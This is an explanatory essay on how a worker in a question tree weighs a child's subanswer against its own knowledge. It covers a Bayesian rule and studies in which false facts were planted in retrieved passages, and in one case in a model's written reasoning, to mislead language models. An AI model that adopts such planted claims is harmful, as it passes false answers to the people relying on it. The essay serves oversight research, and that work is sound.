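# How a worker in a question tree weighs its children's answers against its own knowledge

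## The choice a node worker faces when a subanswer looks wrong

A question tree is a method for answering a hard question by splitting it into easier ones. The hard question at the top is the root. The person or language model handling it asks subquestions, and the workers who answer those may ask subquestions of their own. Each question and its worker together form a node. A node that asks a subquestion is the parent, and the node that answers it is the child. Branching is the number of subquestions a node asks, and depth is the number of levels below the root. Trees can grow quickly, as a thought experiment in *Factored Cognition*, a project page from the non-profit research organisation Ought, shows. You have fifteen minutes for a question and can hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself. If you use all 100 copies and each uses 100 of its own, the tree has 10,101 nodes at a depth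 of two.

A node worker is the person or model at a node. Each child returns a subanswer, and the node worker combines these into an answer to its own question, a step called recomposition. The node worker's own knowledge is whatever it would have answered without the subanswers. For a language model, that means what is stored in its trained weights.

A small example will do for most of what follows. The root question is "Was The Shins formed before Paramore?", about two American rock bands. The node worker asks when each band formed, gets back 1996 and 2004, and answers yes. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, print this tree as a sample of their model's work, in a study that also planted mistakes among the subanswers. Now change 1996 to 2006. The root answer flips to no, and nothing on the page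 looks out of order: both years are plausible for a rock band, they don't contradict each other, and the comparison between them is correct. Only a node worker that already knows something about The Shins has a reason to stop. (Had the child returned 1999, it would have been just as wrong and the root answer would have survived, since 1999 also comes before 2004.)

AI oversight researchers study question trees to learn how to supervise systems on tasks that no single person can do or judge. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes iterated amplification, in which a human answers a question with the help of several copies of a model, the model trains on the team's answers, and the cycle repeats. Factored cognition is the more general hypothesis that small contributions from workers who don't know the big picture can add up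 to good answers to hard questions. In both cases, the quality of the supervision is limited by how well node workers use the answers they get back.

### What each worker can see

In a 2018 talk, Ought described the basic unit as a workspace with one question, a scratchpad, the option of asking subquestions, and a budget to divide among them. Each workspace is deliberately cut off from the others, except for the question that comes in and the subanswers that come back. In its early trials with volunteers, Ought mostly allowed only 90 seconds per workspace, but came to think that a cap on text, such as 400 characters read or written, would work better than the frantic pace.

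Current software works in much the same way. The models in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) open a separate context for a subproblem, solve it there and return only the answer to the parent. Such a parent would see "2006", but not the web page that the child misread or any hesitation the child had along the way. The child's information is limited too. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), an orchestrating model hands out pieces of a large project in machine-checkable mathematics. Each sub-agent sees only the instructions, notes and files that the orchestrator chose to pass on, not the orchestrator's conversation.

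When a subanswer looks wrong, the node worker can accept it, override it with its own knowledge, or check it. Checking uses budget, and it is much easier for some questions than others. In one task from Christiano and colleagues' experiments, the goal is to find the distance between two points in a network. The "human" in this task is a hand-coded algorithm with no prior knowledge of the answer. It asks for the first point on the path from x to y, looks up whether that point is a neighbour of x, and returns "?" if it isn't. The check works because a correct subanswer must satisfy a condition that is easy to verify. A subanswer such as the year 2006 doesn't have to satisfy any such condition. A node worker with budget left could ask a further subquestion, such as when The Shins released their first album (2001), but it would first have to suspect a mistake.

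### Two ways to get it wrong

A node worker makes a false acceptance when it uses a wrong subanswer and a false rejection when it discards a right one. Passing 2006 up the tree is a false acceptance, and discarding 1996 because of a vague memory that The Shins came along around 2005 is a false rejection. Both errors harm the root's answer equally.

An invented example shows how the two relate. Suppose a node worker answering 400 yes/no subquestions alone would get 75% of them right. A child answers the same questions, and its mistakes are independent of the node worker's. The table gives the counts for a child that is right 70% of the time and one that is right 85% of the time.

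| Out of 400 subquestions | Child right 70% of the time | Child right 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 210 | 255 |
| Only the node worker right | 90 | 45 |
| Only the child right | 70 | 85 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 15 |

With the weaker (70%) child, a node worker that accepts everything makes 120 false acceptances, 90 of them on answers that contradict its own, and no false rejections. A node worker that trusts itself whenever there is a contradiction makes 30 false acceptances and 70 false rejections. One that tosses a coin over each contradiction averages 75 and 35. A worker that treats every contradiction alike can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other, and how much each changes depends on the child. With the 70% child, going from always accepting to always overriding removes 90 false acceptances and adds 70 false rejections, which is a modest gain. With the 85%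 child, the same change removes 45 and adds 85, which is worse overall.

Experiments usually measure the adoption rate, the share of cases in which the node worker uses a supplied answer that contradicts its own. If every supplied answer is wrong, a low adoption rate looks like good judgement, and a worker that overrode every supplied answer would get a perfect score. The same worker would discard 85 correct subanswers in the right-hand column above.

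### The Bayesian rule for one subanswer

The table already contains the rule. With the weaker child, the two workers contradict each other on 160 questions, and the node worker is right on 90 of those, or 56%. In general, let c be the node worker's confidence in its own answer B, and r the share of such questions that the child gets right, whichever answer is true. The child returns A. Either B is true and the child has slipped, which has probability c(1 − r), or A is true and the child has it right, which has probability (1 − c)r. After hearing A, then:

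belief in B = c(1 − r) / [c(1 − r) + (1 − c)r]

A node worker that is 75% sure of B should keep B when a child that is right 70% of the time answers A, because the worker's belief in B falls only to 56% (0.225 / 0.400). If the child is right 85% of the time, the worker's belief in B falls to 35% (0.1125 / 0.325), and it should switch to A.

The worker's own answer, B, is more likely to be right than the child's as long as c(1 − r) > (1 − c)r, where c is the worker's confidence in B and r is the child's accuracy. The cr terms cancel, leaving c > r, so the worker should switch to the child's answer when r exceeds c. The same comparison between the two candidates holds for questions with many possible answers, such as a year, if wrong guesses are spread evenly over the alternatives. Often they aren't, because some mistakes are more common than others.

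The rule can produce fewer errors than always accepting or always overriding, because c varies from question to question. Suppose the node worker's 75% is an average, and it is 95% sure on half of the 400 questions and 55% sure on the rest. The child is right 70% of the time throughout. Under the rule, the node worker keeps its own answer on the first 200 questions, takes the child's on the others, and makes 70 errors. Always accepting would give 120 errors, and always overriding would give 100. The gain depends on the node worker being surer of the answers it is more likely to get right, so one that is equally sure of everything gains nothing.

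Following the rule can also hide a loss of confidence. The node worker that heard A from the 70% child still answers B, but its belief in B has dropped from 75% to 56%. If it can return only an answer, its parent receives B with no indication of how close the call was.

Independence is a strong assumption when parent and child are copies of one model, because both can make the same mistake when they share training, a source or a premise. If the node worker is still right 75% of the time and the child 70%, but both are wrong on 60 of the 400 questions instead of the 30 in the table, then only the node worker is right on 60 questions and only the child on 40. The threshold has not moved, because the more accurate of the two is still more likely to be right when they contradict each other, now 60% of the time instead of 56%. But there are 100 contradictions instead of 160, and twice as many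 wrong subanswers that the node worker has no reason to question, which a rule for handling disagreement can't catch.

### Where the two numbers come from

A node worker rarely knows c or r, and comparing the child's answers with its own is a misleading way to estimate r. In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006), Adam Elga imagines two friends who judge a long series of horse races and never learn the results. You start out thinking your friend is as good a judge as you are, but each time you disagree, you are 70% confident that you are right. After enough races you will be nearly certain that you are the better judge, even though you have only compared your friend's answers with your own. Elga takes this to be absurd. He concludes that the probability you give to being right in a disagreement should be the one you would have given before thinking the question through, conditional on whatever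 you then learn about the circumstances. If you consider your friend an equal and have no other information, that probability is one half, which is also what the formula gives when c = r.

A node worker's long record of overriding its children is no evidence that they are unreliable. The worker has to estimate r from questions where somebody verified the answer. Similarly, c has to match how often the worker is right, so "75% sure" has to mean that it is right on about three in four of the questions where it feels that sure.

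Elga discusses a rival view on which whoever read the evidence correctly may stand firm despite disagreement. That may be the right account of rationality, but it is no use as an instruction, because a node worker with a false memory of 2005 feels just as entitled to stand firm as one with a true memory of 1996.

The clause about circumstances matters a great deal. In a case Elga takes from the existing debate, two friends work out shares of the bill for a modest dinner, and one gets $28 while the other gets $280. You can think your friend is as good at arithmetic as you are and still be confident that $280 is wrong, because even before doing the sum you would have expected answers that seem absurd to you to usually be mistakes. In the rule's terms, r is lower for absurd answers than for this child's answers in general. A node worker that received 1806 as the year The Shins formed could reject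 it on these grounds, however good the child's record, but it could not reject 2006 this way because that year isn't absurd.

### What the child has and what the parent has

Elga's friends have the same evidence. Parents and children in a tree mostly don't, and the differences run in both directions.

Often the child has seen something that the parent has not. In a later set of Ought experiments, the person judging answers about a music review could read at most 650 characters of it, while the experts who supplied the answers read the whole review. In another design, some participants acted as "oracles" with unlimited budgets and full background information, and answered selected subquestions directly. A child may also have a search engine, a calculator or more time. When the child has the source text and the parent only vaguely remembers it, r will usually be well above c, and the node worker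 should accept the subanswer even if it is surprising.

The parent knows the wider question and the other subanswers, so it may know that the question is about The Shins the band and not some namesake. Elga's treatment of this situation is the most useful part of his paper for designing a tree. He imagines a weather forecaster whose judgement you trust completely, and who puts the chance of rain at 5%. She doesn't know that you have been secretly seeding the clouds. You should believe what she would believe if she knew about the seeding, rather than adopting her 5% or ignoring her. A person usually has to guess what that would be, but a node worker can often find out by adding the missing fact to the subquestion and asking again.

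Some subanswers that look wrong are correct answers to a badly phrased subquestion. A child asked "When did the band form?" in an isolated workspace has to guess which band. Accepting its reply is a mistake, but so is counting the reply against the child's reliability, because the subquestion was unclear. Radhakrishnan and colleagues noticed that their model sometimes wrote subquestions that were unanswerable without more context, and sometimes repeated them unchanged when no answer came back.

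## Wrong figures planted in a document, from plausible to absurd

The rule for weighing a subanswer needs two inputs, the node worker's confidence and the child's accuracy. The worked examples supplied both, but a language model reading a document is given neither. Many AI products use retrieval-augmented generation, which looks up web pages or files and pastes passages from them into the prompt before the model answers. When a passage contradicts what the model learned in training, the model is in much the same position as a node worker with a doubtful subanswer. Researchers can create this conflict by editing the passage.

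*Task Matters* (2025) recounts that studies from 2021 and 2022 found that models tended to stick to their own knowledge, while work from 2023 found that they often gave it up when the contrary evidence was strong and convincing. The believability of the planted text seems to matter a lot, and the first experiment below varied this.

### Grading the errors

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) uses pages on six subjects: drug doses from a medical reference site, Olympic records, news stories from March 2024, and Wikipedia articles for years, people's names and places. GPT-4o wrote a question with a short answer for each page, over 1,200 in all. Each model answered first without the page, which the researchers took as its own answer, and then with an excerpt from the page in the prompt.

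Next, the researchers changed the answer inside the excerpt. They multiplied numbers by each of ten factors between 0.1 and 10, and moved years by 20 to 100 in either direction. They changed names and places slightly, significantly or comically, so Bob Green became Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

An earlier version of the paper, *How faithful are RAG models?* (2024), includes a question about the dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug. The original excerpt gives 30 mg, but without it the model answered 20 mg. The ten factors change 30 mg to 3, 6, 12, 24, 36, 45, 60, 90, 150 and 300 mg, and the model sees one of these at a time. A dose of 24 mg is plausible, whereas 300 mg is fifteen times the model's answer. Because 20 mg is wrong according to the page, the original excerpt tests whether the model accepts a correction, and the altered excerpts test whether it replaces one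 wrong figure with another. Measuring false acceptance requires questions that the model answers correctly without the excerpt.

The table covers both kinds of case for all six models. In cases missing from both pairs of columns, the model gave a third answer.

| Model | Only the model was right: used the planted answer | Only the model was right: kept its own | Only the passage was right: used the passage | Only the passage was right: kept its own |
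|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 90.1% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 88.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 86.0% | 7.4% |
| Llama-3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 79.3% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 90.3% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 84.1% | 5.7% |

GPT-4o replaced a correct answer with a planted one in 61% of cases, although it was one of the strongest models of its day. Llama-3 adopted planted answers less often, but not because it had better judgement: it kept its correct answer in only 21% of cases and often produced an answer that was neither its own nor the planted one. False rejection was rare in every model, between 4% and 7%.

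Wu and colleagues score overall accuracy as if the two kinds of case were equally common, so a worker that always used the passage would get 50%, as would one that always kept its own answer. Claude Opus got 74.3%, GPT-4o 61.5%, and Llama-3 exactly 50.0%. These scores show how well each model told the two kinds of case apart, but not how often it would go wrong in use, because real documents are wrong much less often than this, as the researchers acknowledge.

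The researchers also added four more documents to the prompt. GPT-4o's adoption of the planted answer fell from 58% to 38%, while its use of correct passages fell only from 90% to 87%. Claude Opus's adoption of the planted answer fell only from 29% to 24%, while its use of correct passages fell from 90% to 78%.

### The size of the error and the model's confidence

Models adopted a planted value less often the further it was from their own answer. For numbers, the researchers measured distance as a ratio, so a dose ten times too high is as far off as one ten times too low. The models that did best overall adopted planted values less often at small distances, and their adoption rate also fell faster as the distance grew. At the same distance, Claude Opus adopted wrong values about 30% less often than GPT-4o. The distance at which a model went back to its own answer varied by model and subject.

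This roughly matches the Bayesian rule for absurd answers, such as the $280 dinner share in Elga's example. The protection is weakest for small errors. The smallest change to a year in the Wikipedia questions was 20 years, while the false 2006 for The Shins is only ten years off.

The model also adopted the passage's value less often when it was more confident in its own answer. The researchers measured confidence as the average probability the model assigned to the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the answer it gave without the passage. In GPT-4, each additional ten percentage points of confidence went with adopting the passage's value 4.5 points less often for years, the largest effect, and 1 point less often for news, the smallest. The average across subjects was 2.3 points.

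This response is weak compared with the rule's abrupt switch at c = r. At the average slope, adoption differs by only 23 points between an answer the model gives almost no probability and one it is certain of.

Part of the trouble may be that token probability is a poor estimate of c. GPT-4o's answers about people's names had an average probability of 85%, but only 45% of them were correct. Llama-3's average over all six subjects was 73%, but only 23% of its answers were correct. On Olympic records, GPT-4o's average was 50%, but 63% of its answers were correct. A node worker using these numbers as c would override its children far too often on names and not often enough on Olympic records.

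### Comparing the two probabilities

Token probabilities can help rank answers even when they are badly scaled, and Wu and colleagues used this to build a correction. The model answers once without the passage and once with it, and the system returns the answer with the higher average token probability. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the even mix from 61.5% to 69.3%.

But the probabilities for answers without a passage were spread almost evenly, while those for answers with a passage were heavily skewed. So the researchers replaced each probability with its percentile among answers of the same kind. An answer from memory at the 80th percentile now beats an answer from a passage at the 60th. With this change, GPT-4o reached 75.4%, GPT-3.5 rose from 53.9% to 70.1%, and Llama-3 rose from 50.0% to 64.9%.

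On the scale of the table above, the correction cut GPT-4o's false acceptances from 61% to about 21% of the cases in which only the model was right, but raised its false rejections from 4% to about 17% of the cases in which only the passage was right. Simply keeping the model's own answer more often doesn't explain the gain in accuracy. When the researchers replaced answers with the model's own at random until the rate of false rejections was the same, accuracy was only 57.5%.

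Whether the correction is worthwhile depends on how accurate the source is. Counting only these two errors, GPT-4o's correction reduces the total unless the contradictions in which only the passage is right outnumber those in which only the model is right by more than about three to one. For the node worker in the earlier example, which is right 75% of the time and makes mistakes independently of its child's, the ratio reaches three to one when the child is about 90% accurate. With a more accurate child, the worker would do better without the correction.

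To use this method, a node worker would have to answer each subquestion itself before seeing the child's reply, which adds one answer per subquestion. It would also need a record of earlier answers to compute percentiles from, and access to its token probabilities, which some companies don't provide for their models.

### When the document is right

ClashEval's questions about corrections used pages that the researchers had also turned into test material. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024), Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues looked only at corrections and left the documents unaltered. They took six existing sets of questions that come with a source text and had each model answer without the text. They then dropped every question that the model got right, and every question where its wrong answer didn't contradict the text.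 In one of the remaining cases, the model answered that the inventor Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, but according to the passage he caught cholera.

With the passage in the prompt, the models rarely repeated their old mistake. Llama2-7B did so on 0.4% to 3.4% of questions, depending on the question set, and Mixtral-8x7B on 0.1% to 6.2%. Kortukov and colleagues compare this with 2021 work in which models kept their own answers up to 75% of the time on one of the same question sets. But in that work the models' answers were right and the passages were false, sometimes absurdly so. In one, the British fashion designer Mary Quant guards the gates of heaven instead of Saint Peter. A model is right to ignore such a passage, and it would be a mistake to count that as stubbornness.

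Few of these failed corrections were false rejections. Llama2-7B gave the right answer in 77% of cases on average, kept its old answer in 1.6%, and switched to another wrong answer in the remaining 21%. Mixtral's averages were almost the same. Some of these wrong answers probably came from misreading a long passage, which would be less of a problem for a node worker whose child returns a single line.

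This experiment has the opposite limitation to the early ones. Every passage was correct, so a model that believed whatever it read would have scored very well. The researchers conclude that it is not a significant practical problem if models ignore documents that contradict them, which is reasonable when somebody has already verified the documents. But this conclusion gives no guidance on how a node worker should treat a child that is sometimes wrong.

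### Its own mistake in the text

In the few cases where the model kept its old answer, that answer was more likely to appear somewhere in the passage. For example, one question asked who the main performer was at the Super Bowl 50 halftime show. The model's own answer was Beyoncé, and the passage names Coldplay as the headliner but mentions Beyoncé as a guest. When Llama2-7B kept its wrong answer, that answer appeared in the passage 32% to 88% of the time, compared with 5% to 28% over all the questions. The model was 4 to 11 percentage points more likely to keep its wrong answer when the passage contained it.

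Kortukov and colleagues then tested whether the mention itself was responsible by blanking out the first token of the wrong answer wherever it occurred. On one question set, Llama2-7B's rate of keeping its mistake fell from 2.2% to 0.7%. But accuracy didn't improve, and in most sets it dropped slightly, which suggests that the models had misread some of these passages anyway and now gave a different wrong answer.

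They also did the reverse, adding the model's wrong answer after the passage, introduced by the words "Unrelated text". This would not mislead a human reader. Llama2-7B kept its wrong answer on 12.5% of questions in one set, up from 1.4%, and on 12.0% in another, up from 0.4%. Mixtral's rate rose from 6.2% to 16.1% on its worst set.

In a question tree, this matters in both the child's reply and the node worker's own notes. A careful child might report that The Shins formed in 1996 although some sites give 2005. If the worker falsely remembers 2005, it then sees its mistake repeated in the reply, so the more informative reply may lead to a worse result. If a procedure has the worker write down an answer before reading the child's, as the probability comparison does, it is safer to keep that answer out of the prompt in which the worker reads the child's reply. The experiment didn't test notes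 of that kind, but a bare mention labelled as irrelevant was enough to have an effect.

### Context heads and memory heads

Attention heads are components that carry information from earlier text to the point where the model is writing. In a prompt like "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:", the model can copy London from the text or recall Warsaw from training. In 2023 Yu, Merullo and Pavlick reported that some heads promote the answer in the text and others the memorised one. If that division were stable, an engineer could adjust how much a node worker defers to its children's answers by turning the right heads up or down.

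Later work found that the heads don't form two stable, opposed groups. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Li, Chen and Tong in which "context heads" and "memory heads" switched roles after a slight change in the degree of conflict. The effect of adjusting several heads at once also wasn't the sum of their separate effects. So a head that makes a model resist one planted answer may make it accept another. Li and colleagues proposed a more robust way to intervene.

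Fouilhé and colleagues also looked at where in the network the outcome becomes visible. After each layer, they converted the model's internal state into probabilities for the next word and compared the probabilities of the two capitals. In all the model families they tested, a decisive gap between the two appeared only in the second half of the layers.

### What the 2026 studies change

ClashEval and Kortukov and colleagues' study tested models from 2023 and 2024, which companies have since replaced several times. Neither of the 2026 papers here repeats the test with graded errors, but both are relevant to interpreting the older results.

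Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 openly available models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, on false statements about capitals and five other kinds of fact. Larger models gave the memorised answer more often, partly because small models have memorised less. Without a planted statement, Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters couldn't name the author of any book in the test, so their willingness to accept a false one doesn't measure deference. An adoption rate is only meaningful if someone has checked that the model knew the correct answer, as Wu and colleagues did.

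The relation with confidence is less clear than it looked in 2024. How often a country's name occurs in ordinary text is a rough guide to how firmly a model has learnt facts about it. Of the 31 models, 17 clearly relied more on memory when the country's name was more common, but Qwen3-32B, the largest, showed no such relation. The researchers suggest that models trained on far more text may store even rare facts firmly, or that their measure of word frequency doesn't match the real training data. A simpler explanation may be that Qwen3-32B gave the memorised capital on only about 2% of prompts in this format, leaving little variation for name frequency to explain.

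Post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, made Qwen3 models rely on memory less, by 13 percentage points on average, but made the instruction-following version of Ministral-3 rely on it more, by 21 points. Rewording the question could change a single model's reliance on memory by up to 95 points. The adoption rate therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, and ClashEval's ranking of six models with one standard prompt may not hold for other prompts. These tests used short text completions, with no room for the models to reason before answering, so a node worker that thinks first could behave differently.

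Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, tested newer commercial models, mainly Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked the model 500 questions about popular misconceptions, such as whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and gave it the common false belief as its source passage. It answered 15.0% correctly. They didn't measure the model's accuracy without the passage, so this result doesn't give an adoption rate. It still fits with the effect of distance in ClashEval, because popular misconceptions are very plausible errors. A child could also easily return one, because it may have learnt the misconception from the same texts as its parent.

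In a larger test, Chen and colleagues altered the passages for 2,250 questions, for example by swapping a name or a date. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 63.0% with the altered passages and 84.9% on the same questions with the originals. It scored 44.7% with no passage, so many altered passages must still have contained useful information. They then had the model write out the passage's answer and its own answer, compare them, find the claim behind any conflict, and check that claim against established facts before deciding. Accuracy on the altered passages rose to 78.1%.

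The written comparison may not determine a model's answer. When the researchers inserted a sentence into it saying that there was no conflict and that the model would trust the passage completely, Gemini's accuracy fell to 28.0%. Three Claude models from the 4.5 and 4.6 generations had also gained from the procedure, by 2 to 5 points, but the same insertion barely affected them. Their written reasons may not cause their answers, so a parent shouldn't assume that a node worker's explanation for an override is what caused it.

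The procedure also lowered Gemini's accuracy on the original, correct passages, from 84.9% to 67.2%. By these figures, checking every passage for conflicts improves overall accuracy only if more than about 54% of the passages are false. If 15% are false, which is the error rate of the better child in the earlier example, Gemini would get about 82% right by using the passages as given and 69% by checking them all.

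## The same wrong sentence shown in different ways

Two early studies of models reading false passages appear to contradict each other. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) trained models on two sets of questions, then altered the passages that held the answers. Models trained on one set still gave the answer they had learnt in up to 20% of cases, and models trained on the other did so in up to 75%. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave eight newer models two passages that contradicted answers the models had just given about films, books, people and places. When the models chose between the two answers, they kept their own only 2% to 16% of the time.

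If the first of these results holds, node workers need a push to use their subanswers, and if the second holds, they need a push to doubt them. Much of the difference between the results comes from how the researchers wrote and presented the false text, and the designer of a question tree controls some of the same things.

### Swapped names and freshly written passages

Longpre and colleagues used software to find questions whose answer was a name, date or number. They then replaced that answer throughout the passage with another of the same kind. In one passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan instead of Germany in 1917. If a model still answered Germany, they counted that as a failure, although in a question tree it would be a correct override.

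Xie and colleagues had each model answer a question without a passage and write a paragraph of background supporting its answer. ChatGPT then wrote a passage supporting a different answer, making up evidence as needed. For a question about the capital of the Kingdom of France, it wrote that the capital was Néma and that the royal palace was there.

They also tried the older method on the same models, swapping the name inside the paragraph the model had written. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM2 in particular then kept their own answers. One altered passage made London the capital of the USA but left in the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT still answered Washington D.C. Everything in such a passage except the swapped name points to the original answer, whereas a freshly written passage has no such leftover details.

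Training also affects how much a model defers to a passage. In the 2021 study by Longpre and colleagues, when one model gave either the original or the planted answer, it gave the original 29.5% of the time on questions from its training set and 1.5% of the time on new questions whose answers had not appeared in training. Adding altered passages to the training data cut the 29.5% to 2.6%. It also raised accuracy on the new questions with unaltered passages from 32.9% to 40.0%, because those passages were right and the model had learned to defer to them. A node worker trained this way would reject fewer correct subanswers, but it would also lose most of its resistance to wrong ones.

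Xie and colleagues' low figures aren't all false acceptances either. They kept questions that the model had answered wrongly on its own, and GPT-4 had been wrong on 49% of the questions from this set. On those questions, the contradicting passage supported the right answer, so a model that followed it was accepting a correction.

A child's mistakes probably resemble the freshly written passages more than the swapped names. A child that misreads a web page reports its mistake in its own words, so its reply contains nothing from the page that would reveal the error.

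### One sentence, before and after the model answers

A child may return only a sentence, and *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested such sentences on five more recent models. It took 450 questions from PopQA, which Xie and colleagues had used for facts about films, books, people and places, and wrote a sentence for each, stating as fact a wrong answer of the right type. One sentence named David Nutter as the director of an obscure film that Gus Trikonis had directed.

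The simplest prompt gave the sentence and then the question. Another first restated the model's earlier answer ("You said..."), then gave the sentence and the question. In a longer version, the model's earlier answer appeared in the conversation as its own reply, and the next message began with "New source disagrees.", gave the sentence and repeated the question. Finally, for 100 of the questions, the prompt told the model to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model gave the planted answer.

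| Model | Sentence alone | Reminded of its answer | After answering in an earlier turn | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 94.2% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 98.2% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 97.1% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 80.2% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

These rates are much higher than the 31% to 63% at which ClashEval's models gave up correct answers, although the models are newer. Some of the difference comes from the questions, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 52% of them correctly by itself. But that can't be the main reason, because on the questions it had answered correctly, it still gave the planted answer 93.2% of the time when the prompt reminded it of its own answer. A flat statement directly before a question may also look like a premise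 to work from, as in a logic puzzle, and nothing in the simplest prompt suggests otherwise. A node worker's prompt that pastes in a child's answer without saying where it came from would look much like that prompt.

Answering first made the models' own knowledge count for more, particularly on well-known facts. Jeripity Venkata divided the questions into three equal groups by the monthly Wikipedia page views of their subjects. With the sentence alone, popularity made little difference, except to Llama. After answering in an earlier turn, Claude gave the planted answer on 95.3% of the least-viewed subjects and 71.7% of the most-viewed, and GPT-5.5's rates were almost identical. Llama's rate was 84.6% on the least-viewed subjects and 53.8% on the most-viewed, while Gemini's barely differed. This pattern is in the direction the Bayesian rule implies, because a model is usually more likely to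 be right about a famous film than an obscure one. But Claude and GPT-5.5 still abandoned their answers on about 72% of the best-known subjects, which is far too much deference to a source that was wrong every time.

Jeripity Venkata attributes the change to commitment, since the model's answer appears in the conversation as its own words instead of as a claim by the user. But his two-turn prompt, unlike the reminder, also states that a new source disagrees. That statement alone might make a model more careful, and he didn't test the two separately. A designer could use both by having the node worker answer the subquestion before reading the child's reply, and having the software point out a disagreement only when there is one. Like ClashEval's probability comparison, this adds one answer per subquestion.

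Every planted sentence in this test was false, so the test couldn't show whether a worker that commits to its own answer first also rejects more true sentences. Kortukov and colleagues found that a model was more likely to repeat its own mistake when the mistake appeared somewhere in the text, and a visible first answer can put it there. A worker that commits first could therefore accept fewer false answers but reject more true ones, and whether that helps overall depends on how accurate the child is.

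The study is an unreviewed preprint by a single author, and some of its details are unreliable. A program scored the answers by searching for matching words of at least six letters, which can miss short surnames. Some planted answers were absurd, such as an Assyrian king as the father of the American senator Rand Paul. DeepSeek's 53.4% also overstates its resistance, because about a quarter of its answers in that condition matched neither its own answer nor the planted one. In his discussion, Jeripity Venkata gives GPT-5.5's rate on well-known facts as 94.6%, his figure for obscure facts, instead of 71.0%.

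He also proposes a framework of three "regimes" to explain why earlier studies disagreed: a document by itself, a document competing with an answer the model has already given, and a task that specifies which source to use. His account of those studies needs checking against the originals. He gives Longpre and colleagues' result as about 47% across seven models, which doesn't match the figures they report. He also credits one paper to Augenstein and others, but the identifier he lists and the findings he describes are from Xie and colleagues' paper. So one of the four contradictions he says the framework resolves is a contrast within a single paper.

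### Bare answers, explanations and repetition

A worker that has written down its reasoning already has one piece of evidence for its answer when the child replies. Xie and colleagues tested a similar situation by showing ChatGPT a paragraph that supported its own answer alongside a passage that contradicted it. ChatGPT chose the contradicting answer 56.7% of the time. When they cut the contradicting passage down to its bare answer, the figure fell to 18.8%. Doing the same to the supporting paragraph made almost no difference.

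This suggests that a node worker with its own reasoning in view may reject a child's "1996" but accept the same date at the end of a paragraph, even though the paragraph may not make the date more likely to be right. The worker may also underrate evidence that comes in pieces, as it usually does in a tree, where each child returns one subanswer. On questions that need several facts, Xie and colleagues split the evidence ChatGPT had relied on into separate items but left the opposing passage whole, and ChatGPT switched to the opposing passage in 38.2% of cases.

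*Task Matters* tests explanations more directly. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University had a language model expand a contradicting passage with reasons why the passage's answer was right and the tested model's answer was wrong. In both of the study's tasks below, the tested model had to write its own explanation before choosing an answer, whether or not the passage gave reasons. When the instruction was to answer from the passage alone, the added reasons raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B, an openly available model, from 70% to 86%. When the instruction was to ignore the passage and answer from memory, they lowered its accuracy from 26% to 4%. The added reasons made the model follow the passage more in both tasks.

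To check whether extra length was responsible, the researchers repeated the original passage until it was about as long as the version with an explanation. This also made models rely on the passage more. In one task, the models saw two passages with opposing answers and had to report both. Among the responses that failed to do this, 23% gave only the answer that contradicted the model's belief. When the researchers repeated the passage with that answer, the share was 48%.

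Repetition is a particular risk in a tree because the same mistake can reach a node worker several times. A child might restate its answer in a summary, or three children might consult the same faulty web page. Under the Bayesian rule, three replies should count as three pieces of evidence only if their errors are independent, but a model may respond to the number of mentions. Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4 kept its own answer 65% of the time when one passage supported it and one contradicted it, and 50% of the time when they added a second contradicting passage. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) shows a similar pattern in older models. These models gave 2% to 15% of their answers from memory when the researchers had altered every retrieved passage, but leaned towards the original answer when some passages remained unaltered.

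A designer could reduce these effects by asking every child to reply in the same short form, with its evidence in a separate field, and by merging replies that rely on the same source.

### Telling the model which source to use

Changing the instruction made the largest difference in Jeripity Venkata's test. When he told the models to use only the document, all five gave the planted answer in essentially every case. When he told them to use their own knowledge, they gave it in between 6% and 71% of cases. Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini followed the second instruction much better than Llama and DeepSeek did.

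The low rates don't mean that the models gave their own answers the rest of the time. The results broken down by popularity imply that Claude gave the planted answer on 5 of the 100 questions and Gemini on 6. These counts produce the published rates of 7.6% and 11.8% only if 34 of Claude's answers and 49 of Gemini's are left out, presumably because the scoring program matched them to neither source. Jeripity Venkata's statement that Claude gave its trained answer 92.4% of the time is therefore too strong.

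*Task Matters* gives a less comfortable picture of the same instruction. The researchers first identified questions on which a model consistently accepted one answer and rejected another, and then showed it the same passages with five different tasks:

- copy out the sentence that answers the question
- answer from the passage alone
- ignore the passage and answer from memory
- combine the passage with its own knowledge and report both answers
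- report what two opposing passages claim

A passage could agree with the model's belief, contradict it plausibly or contradict it implausibly. For example, if the model believes that a boulder made the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, Mars's gravity is a plausible alternative and a dance party is an implausible one.

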